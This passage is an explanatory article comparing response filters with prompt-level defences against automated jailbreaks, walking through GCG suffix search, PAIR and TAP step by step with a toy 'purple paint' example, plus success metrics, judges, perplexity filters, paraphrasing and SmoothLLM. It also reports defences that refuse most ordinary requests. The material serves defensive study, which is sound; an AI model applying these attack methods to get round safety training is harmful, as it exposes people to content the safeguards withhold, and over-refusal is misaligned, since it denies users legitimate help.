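# Filtering responses versus defending prompts against automatically generated jailbreaks

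## Jailbreaks and the points where a system can stop them

A large language model is a program that takes in one sequence of tokens, the prompt, and produces another, the response. Tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The company that runs a chatbot usually puts standing instructions before the user's message. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) point out in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* that the instructions and the message reach the model as a single token sequence, with no separate channel that marks some words as rules and others as requests.

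A model trained only on internet text will answer harmful questions as well as harmless ones. Developers therefore add safety training, which is meant to make the model less likely to cause harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the principal method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's responses and training adjusts the model towards the kind they rate highly. One result of safety training is that the model refuses some requests. For example, a user who asks how to make a bomb gets an apology instead of instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it would normally refuse to produce.

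Real examples of harmful content are unpleasant to print, and experts disagree about where harm begins. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) avoids both problems by defining a response as unsafe exactly when it contains the word "purple". Similarly, suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to explain how to mix purple paint. The chatbot refuses when a user asks, "How do I mix purple paint?" Another user jailbreaks it by asking for a scene in which an old painter teaches an apprentice to match the colour of ripe plums, and in the chatbot's response the painter explains that red and blue make purple.

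People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Programs now produce them in bulk. Some use a gradient-guided search to find a string of mostly unreadable tokens to add to the request. Others use a second language model to write, test and revise fluent prompts.

Safety training leaves room for both because it teaches the model to decide when to refuse largely from the wording of the prompt. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* with o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. They gave it two prompts requesting the same figures for a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic material. It answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began by asking how to light the material from a distance. Kim and colleagues found a wider gap when they trained three small models to avoid the word "purple". The models avoided it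 every time on ordinary questions, but in at most 3.5% of cases once the researchers added token strings found by gradient search.

Larger and newer models vary a great deal in how well they resist jailbreaks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' leading models in July 2026 with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

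### From prompt to released answer

Call the prompt x and the guarded model, the model that a defence protects, L. The response is then y = L(x). The user does not necessarily see y, because the operator can insert a further step that either releases it or puts a stock refusal in its place:

x → L → y = L(x) → released answer

The formula describes a single run. Most chatbots choose their tokens partly at random, so the same x can lead to a different y on the next run.

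The operator can also act before the model runs. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) represent a system with two filters as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where the inner filter can block the prompt P and the outer filter can block the response. An attack succeeds only if it passes both filters and the response is still harmful.

The defences differ in the information they use. A prompt-level defence uses x. It may block x or give the model an altered prompt x′, such as a paraphrase of x or x with a safety reminder attached, in which case the response is L(x′). In the paint example, a crude prompt-level defence blocks every prompt that contains the word "purple". It stops the direct question but misses the old painter prompt, which mentions plums and never uses the word "purple".

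A response-level filter computes a verdict f(y) from the response y alone, say 1 for "block" and 0 for "release". If two different prompts lead to the same response, the verdict is therefore the same. A filter that recognises recipes for purple blocks both the answer to the direct question and the painter's speech, provided that each contains the recipe in a form the filter can recognise.

An exchange classifier computes g(x, y), a verdict on the prompt and response together. The response "Red and blue, in equal parts" could describe a flag, but as an answer to a question about purple paint, it is the forbidden recipe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that harm can depend on the prompt in this way, but they study only strings that count as harmful whatever the prompt.

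Much of the literature sorts defences by where they run, which obscures the difference between a response-level filter, f(y), and an exchange classifier, g(x, y). Both run after the model, but the exchange classifier also reads the prompt, which the attacker writes. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn jailbreaks, divides defences into prompt pre-processing, which runs before the model, and response post-processing, which runs after it. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, place "output guards" at the end of the chain, but the guards in that group read the prompt as well as the response. The output check that Bayoumi and colleagues built is strictly a response-level filter. The guarded model re-reads its own answer in a fresh context that contains only that answer and an instruction to review it for harm.

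Developers can also change L itself. Yuan and colleagues, for example, replaced a training signal that rewarded correct refusals with one that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for how helpful the response is and one for how well it follows the safety policy. A seriously unsafe response then gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe partial answer can get more than a bare refusal. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. Although the training signal is based on outputs, the training changes which y the model produces, not whether a particular y is released. It falls outside a comparison of prompt-level and response-level defences, which takes L as given and considers only what a step around it adds. Operators can use this training together with such a step.

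### Attack success and the judge

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful response from the whole defended system. If the model writes the paint recipe but a filter withholds it, the attack has failed.

An attacker often gets several attempts per request. Let q be the underlying request ("explain how to mix purple paint"), as distinct from the prompts x that dress it up. With n requests and up to K attempts at each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common definition, which amounts to

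attack success rate = (number of requests q for which at least one of the K attempts succeeds) / n

The measured success rate depends heavily on K, the number of attempts per request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. Luo and Han describe a rival convention that averages over attempts. If ten requests each get ten attempts and exactly one attempt per request succeeds, one paper can report an averaged rate of 10% and another an at-least-one rate of 100% for identical behaviour.

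A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether a jailbreak attempt succeeded by labelling the response as harmful or not. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the judge as a function of the response and the original harmful request, and stress that it is only an imperfect stand-in for the standard that researchers care about. They observe that one could define harm as "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'" and measure it precisely while learning nothing about safety. The judge also has the attacker's original request, which a response-level filter lacks.

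Judges can disagree widely about whether a jailbreak succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tried them on three models. A judge that searched for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that scored whether the response answered the request, and how specifically and convincingly, counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers then read 50 final responses from one of the tested models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, with neither a refusal nor harmful help.

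The obvious remedy is to check judges against people. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. Experiments on filters should also use different models for filtering and judging, as Bayoumi and colleagues did. Otherwise, the defence will look good simply because it shares the judge's criterion.

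A filter's detection rate is a different quantity. It is the share of attack samples that the filter flags, so it depends on which samples are counted. Xin and colleagues divide the number of flagged responses by the number of harmful requests, including requests that the model refused by itself. If a model refuses 80 of 100 jailbreak prompts and the filter catches 18 of the 20 harmful responses, their formula gives a detection rate of 18%. The rate is 90% when only the harmful responses are counted, and two of the 100 attacks get through.

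### Why one rate is not enough

A defence can achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. Kim and colleagues give the example of a system that always outputs "I don't know", which is perfectly safe but useless. A defence must therefore also be judged by its false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defended system refuses or blocks. Here are invented results for the paint chatbot on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, such as "What colour is lavender?"

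| System | Harmful requests that succeed | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 40 | 40% | 4 | 4% |
| Selective filter | 10 | 10% | 7 | 7% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0% | 100 | 100% |

The last row has the lowest attack success rate, but the selective filter is the only defence anyone would deploy once false refusals are also considered. It stops 30 more attacks while refusing three more harmless questions. The false refusal rate is also misleading on its own, since a system that answers everything has a rate of zero.

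Small differences in false refusal rates matter more than they appear to in the table, because most users are not attackers. If a service handles a million requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, it refuses about 10,000 more harmless requests a day for each percentage point added to its false refusal rate.

The measured refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests the testers choose. Bayoumi and colleagues used XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts written to resemble dangerous ones. Their two models refused 9.6% and 8.0% of these without any defence, so the increase above that baseline reflects a defence's effect more fairly than the total rate does. The researchers expect far lower rates on ordinary traffic.

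### What the attacker knows and can try

A static evaluation uses attack prompts fixed in advance and written without regard to the defence. It needs few resources and is repeatable, but it doesn't test adaptive attackers, who change their attack in response to the defence or to earlier failures. Using a language model to write the prompts does not by itself make an attack adaptive. Timm and colleagues classify a single rewrite by a model that never sees the target's response as static, and a method that queries the target repeatedly and adjusts as dynamic. They excluded dynamic methods from their July tests, so the clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show how those models fare against an adaptive attacker.

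Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each, without a jailbreak or any change of wording. Their stricter judge found at least one harmful response for half of the requests. An experiment that allows many attempts therefore needs to measure how much of an attack's success comes from adapting the prompt and how much comes from repetition.

The case for testing against adaptive attackers rests largely on *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using methods fitted to each one, including automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12. Some of the defences address prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web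 page that the model processes for an innocent user. The attackers also had large computing budgets, so the results are evidence about worst cases rather than the average attacker.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can compute how a small change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access to scores, the attacker can only send prompts but sees the numerical score the model gives each candidate token. With black-box access to text, the attacker sees only the final answer, as an ordinary chatbot user does. If a filter blocks y, this attacker sees the stock refusal instead of what the model wrote.

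An attacker can have access to the model but not the filter, as when a company runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and study, behind a secret filter. Kim and colleagues nevertheless assume white-box access to the whole system, because attacks developed on one model frequently work on others and secrecy has often failed as a defence. Any filter also requires that someone other than the attacker run the system, since a person running their own copy of L can leave the filter out.

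## How programs generate jailbreak prompts

The best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens, called the suffix, to an unchanged harmful request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG needs white-box access to at least one model.

### Gradient search for a suffix

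Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that maximises the probability that the model's response opens by agreeing to the request. For the paint chatbot, the target opening would be "Sure, here is how to mix purple paint". They reason that a model which has already produced those words will probably continue with the recipe. The search could instead maximise the probability of a particular set of forbidden instructions, but the attacker would then have to fix one exact answer in advance, although many would do, and the resulting suffix would fit only one request.

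The target opening has to repeat the request. If it were only the word "Sure", the search could settle on a suffix that tells the model to ignore the question and tell a joke. The response would then start with "Sure" without answering the request.

Write q for the request, s for the suffix and y* for the target opening, which consists of the tokens y\*₁ to y\*_H. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises the loss

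ℓ(s) = −log p(y\* | q, s) = −Σᵢ log p(y\*ᵢ | q, s, y\*₁, …, y\*ᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, given what comes before it. The probability of the whole opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The loss falls as the opening becomes more likely. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 9.2 when the opening's probability is 1 in 10,000 and about 0.7 when the probability is one half.

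Minimising ℓ is hard because tokens are discrete. An attacker can't make a token slightly different, only swap it for another. A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 640,000 single-token swaps, too many to test at every step. GCG therefore uses gradients to draw up a shortlist:

1. Put 20 placeholder tokens after the request.
2. At each of the 20 positions, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token there. This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary, which estimates how the loss would change if that token took the position. Keep the 256 tokens with the largest predicted falls.
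3. Pick 512 of the resulting 5,120 swaps at random, run the model on each altered prompt and record the actual loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, then go back to step 2.

The swaps have to be tested because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a swap replaces a whole token. The search is called "greedy" because it takes the best candidate in each round without considering later rounds. Zou and colleagues ran it for 500 rounds, testing 256,000 prompts for one suffix.

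Most of GCG's parts existed already. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, also used gradients to propose swaps, but it chose a single position before each round, while GCG considers all positions at once. With the same number of tests per round, AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chat model, produce an exact harmful sentence in 25% of cases, and GCG did so in 88%.

### One suffix for many requests and models

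Repeating this search for every request would take a lot of computation, so Zou and colleagues optimise one suffix against several requests together. The search minimises the sum of the losses, Σⱼ ℓⱼ(s), where j runs over the requests. It starts with one request and adds another whenever the suffix works on all the current ones.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" describes a suffix trained on 25 requests and tested on 100 others. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama 2 7B. Optimising a separate suffix for each request worked less often on Llama 2, in 56% of cases. The paper counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, which is a looser standard than many later judges use.

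The sum can also run over several models, which matters for commercial systems because outsiders can't see their weights. The researchers computed suffixes on two open-weight model families, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then sent them to commercial models with 388 new requests. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests without a suffix and 47.4% with a suffix trained on both families. For GPT-4, the same suffix raised the rate from 8.0% to 29.1%. When the researchers tried several suffixes in turn and counted a request if any of them worked, the rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

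Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models did badly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, so the models share weaknesses. They also found that a longer search does not always help. In one run, the success rate on hidden models rose for the first half of the 500 rounds and then fell, because the suffix had begun to fit peculiarities of the open models it was trained on. The loss on those open models did not go back up.

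Some requests failed on GPT-3.5 even with a suffix. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds on each of these, rewording the readable part of the prompt, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Asking for a tutorial instead of instructions was often enough. A language model can also do this rewording, without access to any model's weights.

### Prompts written and revised by a language model

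*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) automated the rewording with a method called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). PAIR uses an attacking model, the guarded model L and a judge J. The attacker needs only black-box access, sending text to the guarded model and reading its responses. The task is to find a prompt x for which J(x, y) = 1, where y = L(x) is the guarded model's response and J(x, y) is 1 if the judge counts that response as a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.

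The attacking model starts with instructions that state the forbidden goal and suggest role-play, an appeal to logic or an appeal to authority as a style of persuasion. It writes a prompt, which the guarded model answers in a fresh conversation with no record of earlier attempts, and the judge scores the result. If the attempt fails, the prompt, the response and the score go back to the attacking model, which writes how the attempt could be improved and produces a new prompt.

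A run against the paint chatbot could begin with a prompt that names purple and requests a lesson in colour theory. The chatbot refuses. The attacking model writes that naming the colour probably caused the refusal, then generates a prompt for a scene about an old painter and some plums. The judge detects the recipe in the painter's speech, and the run stops.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations of at most three rounds for each request, so PAIR could send the guarded model no more than 90 prompts per request. They preferred many short conversations because most successes came in the first or second round. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, the attacking model tended to keep repeating itself. These results suggest that much of PAIR's success comes from starting with many different prompts, though the method is usually described as one of refinement.

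Against Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests when the open-weight model Mixtral wrote the prompts, but on only 69% when the larger GPT-3.5 wrote them. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its trouble keeping to the required output format. Of the three styles of persuasion, role-play was by far the most effective and alone accounted for 82 successes.

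With Mixtral as the attacker model, PAIR succeeded on 73% of the requests against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It largely failed against Llama 2 (4%) and two early Claude models (3% and 0%). On average, a successful attack on Vicuna took 10 prompts and 34 seconds and cost less than three cents, whereas GCG needed 1.8 hours on a data-centre GPU.

In the same experiments, GCG succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna-13B and 2% on Llama 2, far below the 99% and 56% that Zou and colleagues had reported for suffixes optimised one request at a time. The two studies used different requests, judges and sizes of Vicuna model. Success rates from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which attack is stronger, and comparisons are safer within one experiment.

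### Branching and pruning

Each conversation in PAIR follows a single line of attempts. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned the line into a tree. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), repeats four steps:

1. The attacking model writes four variations of each prompt it has kept so far, using the history of that branch.
2. An evaluating model deletes variations that no longer ask for the forbidden information. A prompt about mixing green paint would go at this point, before the guarded model sees it.
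3. The guarded model answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluating model scores each response from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If no response scores 10, the ten prompts with the highest scores survive into the next round.

The search stops after ten rounds if nothing has worked. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no deletions.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 harmful requests. Vicuna-13B wrote the prompts for both, and GPT-4 judged the responses.

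| Guarded model | TAP: success rate | TAP: mean prompts sent | PAIR: success rate | PAIR: mean prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

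TAP had the higher success rate on every model, and on the GPT models it also sent fewer prompts. To find out why, the researchers removed one part at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they ran that version 40 times and counted a success if any run worked. When they stopped deleting off-topic prompts, the success rate fell to 72% and the average number of prompts sent rose from 22.5 to 55.4. These averages count only prompts that reach the guarded model, so they leave out the deleted prompts that the attacking model still has to write and the evaluating model still has to check.

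TAP does not always outperform PAIR. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around US criminal law, reports that PAIR obtained responses that were much more harmful than TAP's on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma-2B, TAP's scores were close to those of the plain requests in most categories of crime.

Mehrotra and colleagues took prompts that had worked on Vicuna and sent them to GPT-4. The prompts from TAP worked in 7 of 49 cases, those from PAIR in 8 of 47, and those from GCG in none of 50. GCG had done much better when Zou and colleagues tested it on an earlier version of GPT-4. To explain the difference, Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that developers may have updated their models against GCG and that meaningless strings may transfer less well between models.

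### Results on newer models

GCG still works on many older open-weight models. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran it on 50 requests and checked the responses by hand after an automatic screening. It succeeded in 52% of cases on Llama 2 7B, 56% on Llama-3.1-8B, 68% on Qwen-2.5 and 86% on Mistral-7B.

They also tested where in the prompt to insert the adversarial tokens. On Llama 2, they inserted five tokens at every possible position in each of 50 requests and optimised them for 100 rounds. The end of the prompt never gave the lowest loss. Their own method spreads the tokens over positions the model attends to most, which raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 56% to 82%. Gradient attacks are also getting faster. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a way to predict gradients instead of computing them, which roughly doubled the number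 of successful attacks found in a given time wherever GCG worked at all.

GCG hardly works on some newer models. The same paper reports that it failed on every JailbreakBench request tried against Qwen3-4B, with either computed or predicted gradients. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) had full access to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and succeeded on 4.0% of ordinary harmful requests and 12.3% of harmful coding requests. On two far smaller models, the rates for ordinary requests were 62.6% and 39.9%. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack in this way. They may be right, but the three models also come from different developers and had different safety training. The search was also short, with 200 rounds of 100 candidates, less than a tenth of the original number of tests, so a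 longer search might succeed on more than 4.0% of ordinary requests.

GCG can also make a model begin with the target opening without producing anything harmful. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a suffix trained on 25 requests made two mid-sized Qwen2.5 models comply, but on another subject, writing about Marvel characters or offering fitness tips. Their responses averaged 0.049 and 0.026 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B under the same procedure.

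Outside attackers can't run GCG directly on the leading commercial models, so they have to rely on suffixes found elsewhere. Luo and Han tested such suffixes and TAP on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 with 100 harmful requests. As a baseline, they also sent the plain requests the same number of times.

| Prompts sent | Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 15 | 7% | 5% |
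| Request with transferred GCG suffix | 15 | 15% | 2% |
| Plain request | 80 | 11% | 9% |
| TAP | 80 | 36% | 17% |

The GCG suffixes roughly doubled the success rate on GPT-4o and did nothing useful on Claude Sonnet 4. TAP beat the plain request on both, though its 36% on GPT-4o is far below the 94% in the original paper. Luo and Han used a different judge and different requests, and the version of GPT-4o may have changed. Adaptive, another attack that Luo and Han group with GCG, succeeded on 44% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4, so GCG's weak result there does not hold for every attack in its class.

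Fluent prompts remain very effective against models with little safety training. Before adding any filter, Xin and colleagues measured success rates of 94% for PAIR and 98% for TAP on Mistral-7B.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the largest recent test on leading models, covering three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judging models from different companies confirmed it. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. PAIR, with up to 12 rounds in each of eight conversations, succeeded on 7.7% against Opus 4.8 and 4.7% against Fable 5, but a fault stopped its Fable 5 run about halfway through the categories.

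These rates are much lower than those of 2023, but an attacker who needs only one answer can try another request or wording with little effort. Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from returning no text at all to many of the prompts. Among those it did answer, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Comparisons with Fable 5.1 are less reliable because Franco tested it with a newer attacking model.

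Against both Fable models, a little over half of TAP's successes came at the first of its three steps, similar to the early successes in the original PAIR experiments. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite with no feedback worked on 7.6% of requests, almost as many as the full tree search. Fixed disguises (encodings, ciphers, split-up requests and stock role-play templates) did far worse. Franco made nearly 47,000 attempts with them on each of two models, and they succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. GCG was not tested, so these figures don't show how well an optimised suffix would have worked.

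### What the two kinds of attack leave behind

Suppose that GCG and PAIR both succeed against the paint chatbot. GCG's prompt still contains the question "How do I mix purple paint?" word for word, followed by a string of about 20 tokens that hardly anyone would write in that order. The loss ℓ(s) doesn't reward readable text, so the search keeps whichever tokens make the target opening more likely. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a filter for improbable text can easily detect such strings. Jeong and colleagues spread the tokens through the request, but the tokens still don't form readable text.

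PAIR's prompt reads like something a person might send, with no odd string, and it may not contain the original question. TAP's check for off-topic prompts preserves the request's goal but allows its wording to change. Two successful runs on the same request can also produce quite different texts, such as a scene from a novel and a letter from a museum conservator.

The responses these attacks seek have more in common than the prompts do. PAIR and TAP search until a judge finds the forbidden content in the response. GCG uses an agreeable opening as a stand-in for that content, but the opening can be a poor guide to what follows. The Qwen2.5 models agreed and then wrote about fitness, while Franco found that about a fifth of a sample of harmful responses from Fable 5.1 began like a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker had asked for. The GCG prompt for the paint chatbot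 ends in gibberish and the PAIR prompt asks for a story, but each attack succeeds only if the response explains that red and blue make purple.

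## Defences that act on the prompt

When a prompt-level defence blocks a jailbreak, the guarded model has not yet written anything, so there is no harmful text to store, leak or withhold, and the operator does not pay for a response that no user will see. Most of these defences are also easy to install, because they need only the text of the prompt and can be placed in front of any model. Choosing what to look for is harder, because a rule that catches the gibberish GCG produces can miss a story written by PAIR.

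### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that are improbable as text. For a prompt of n tokens x₁ to x_n, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The filter blocks x when PPL(x) exceeds a threshold T. The probabilities p usually come from a small, old model such as GPT-2, so the check takes very little compute.

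Suppose that "How do I mix purple paint?" has seven tokens with a probability of 1/20 each, and that GCG adds 20 tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The average of −log p is then (7 × 3.0 + 20 × 9.2)/27 ≈ 7.6, and the perplexity jumps from 20 to about 2,000. An attacker could hide the string by adding 200 tokens of ordinary prose, which would bring the perplexity of the whole prompt down to about 35. A sliding-window filter closes that gap by scoring every run of w consecutive tokens and keeping the worst:

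PPL_w(x) = max over t of exp(−(1/w) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)), with i running from t to t + w − 1

With w = 10, some window lies wholly inside the gibberish and scores 10,000, however much prose surrounds it.

The threshold T determines how many harmless prompts the filter blocks. In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) set it at 175.57, the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in their test set. The filter therefore passes all of those requests, leaving the model's own safety training to handle them. But those requests don't show how many ordinary prompts the filter would block. Users also paste in serial numbers, tables and text in languages that were rare in GPT-2's training data, and these may have a perplexity above T.

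The filter is highly effective against unreadable strings. Jeong and colleagues tested it with GPT-2 and a threshold of 1,000 on GCG and three of its descendants, placing the adversarial tokens either at the end of the request or throughout it. The attack success rate was 0% in all eight cases, with 50 requests in each. Spreading the tokens had defeated several other defences, but it did not defeat this filter because the tokens are improbable wherever they appear.

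However, the filter detects unreadable text, and a gradient search can produce readable text instead. COLD-Attack, for example, adds a term to the loss that rewards fluency. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* that on Llama 3 8B a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 42% to 0%, but COLD-Attack's only from 35% to 26%. Their own gradient attack finds suffixes of about three tokens, such as "on a computer", and succeeded on 87% of requests despite the filter. They scored success on the same five qualities that steer the attack, which may inflate this figure. Kim and colleagues also adapted attacks to some of these defences in their experiments with the word "purple".

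A perplexity filter is unsuited to catching jailbreak prompts written by a language model, because language models are designed to produce probable text. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) describes fluent jailbreaks whose perplexities overlap with those of harmless prompts. A threshold low enough to catch them would also block harmless prompts.

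### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

A system can also reword a request while keeping its meaning. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried having a language model paraphrase the prompt and giving the guarded model only the paraphrase. This defence is based on the assumption that a jailbreak depends on its exact tokens, while an honest request depends only on its meaning.

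GCG fits that assumption because its suffix has no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. The paint chatbot receives something like "How can I make purple paint?" and refuses. The old painter prompt does not fit, since its paraphrase still asks for a scene in which an elderly artist shows a pupil how to match the colour of plums.

In experiments by Xiu and colleagues, paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 42% to 12% and COLD-Attack's from 35% to 4%. Most of COLD-Attack's suffixes had passed the perplexity filter, which takes less compute than paraphrasing. The three-token suffixes still succeeded on 98% of requests, presumably because a phrase like "on a computer" keeps its meaning when paraphrased.

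Paraphrasing can also weaken fluent jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* reports that it lowered the attack's success rate on every model tested, with the largest fall on Llama 2 70B, from 75% to 24%. The attack relies on prompts unlike those in safety training, so rewriting them in everyday language may remove some of that difference.

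Paraphrasing requires an extra model call for every prompt, including harmless ones, and the paraphrasing model has to process the attack. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises the concern that such a helper model may need its own defence. Jain and colleagues also note that a paraphrase can have unexpected properties, and propose retokenisation as a milder alternative.

Retokenisation changes how a prompt is split into tokens without changing its letters. A common type of tokeniser starts from single characters and merges frequent pairs into longer pieces. The defence skips some merges at random, 20% of them in the version that Jiang and colleagues used, so "purple" might reach the model as "pur" and "ple". Jain and colleagues hypothesised that a GCG suffix depends on a particular combination of tokens, which retokenisation would break. Ordinary text should suffer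 less, because models trained on misspelled text have already learned to read words in fragments. For the same reason, retokenisation should have little effect on PAIR's prompts, since a model that can read an honest request in fragments can also read the old painter prompt that way.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, also exploit the fragility of optimised strings, but they add a vote:

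1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a random q% of the characters in each, by swapping characters, inserting new ones or overwriting a continuous patch.
2. Let the guarded model answer every copy.
3. Let a judge label each response as jailbroken (1) or not (0).
4. Compare the share of jailbroken responses with a margin γ, normally one half. If the share is larger, return one of the jailbroken responses. Otherwise return one of the others.

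For copies x₁ to x_N and a judge J that reads only the response, the vote V is 1 if (1/N) Σⱼ J(L(xⱼ)) > γ and 0 otherwise.

Voting helps only if most of the altered copies fail. Suppose there are N = 6 copies, each succeeds independently with probability α, and a jailbreak needs at least four successes. A brittle suffix with α = 0.3 then succeeds about 7% of the time. A fluent prompt that survives typing errors, with α = 0.9, succeeds about 98% of the time, compared with 90% for a single altered copy.

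SmoothLLM perturbs the prompt, but its vote depends on the judge J, a response-level filter. An operator who trusted J could apply it to a single response and withhold whatever it flagged, avoiding the other N − 1 runs. The vote makes more sense when J is unreliable, because one wrong label out of six rarely changes the result.

Published results against gradient attacks vary widely. Xiu and colleagues report that SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 42% to 2% on Llama 3. Jeong and colleagues, using six copies with 5% of characters changed, measured success rates of 22% to 44%, depending on the type of change. The rates were 76% to 86% when they spread the attack's tokens through the request. Some of their rates are higher than without a defence. They explain that their search normally stops at the first response that GPT-4 accepts as harmful, however weak. The defence blocked the weak successes,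 so the search continued and found stronger ones. An attacker with access to the defended system could do the same.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that character changes give moderate protection against PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, with an unfavourable trade-off in normal performance. The paper's alternative keeps the vote but replaces the typing errors with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases.

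*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the SmoothLLM defence on Qwen2.5-72B with 82 stored PAIR prompts, and none succeeded. But the defended model also refused 95% of ordinary instructions and took about 14 times as long to answer as the undefended model. Because it refused so many ordinary instructions, its success against the PAIR prompts is not evidence that SmoothLLM can recognise a fluent jailbreak.

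### Erase-and-check

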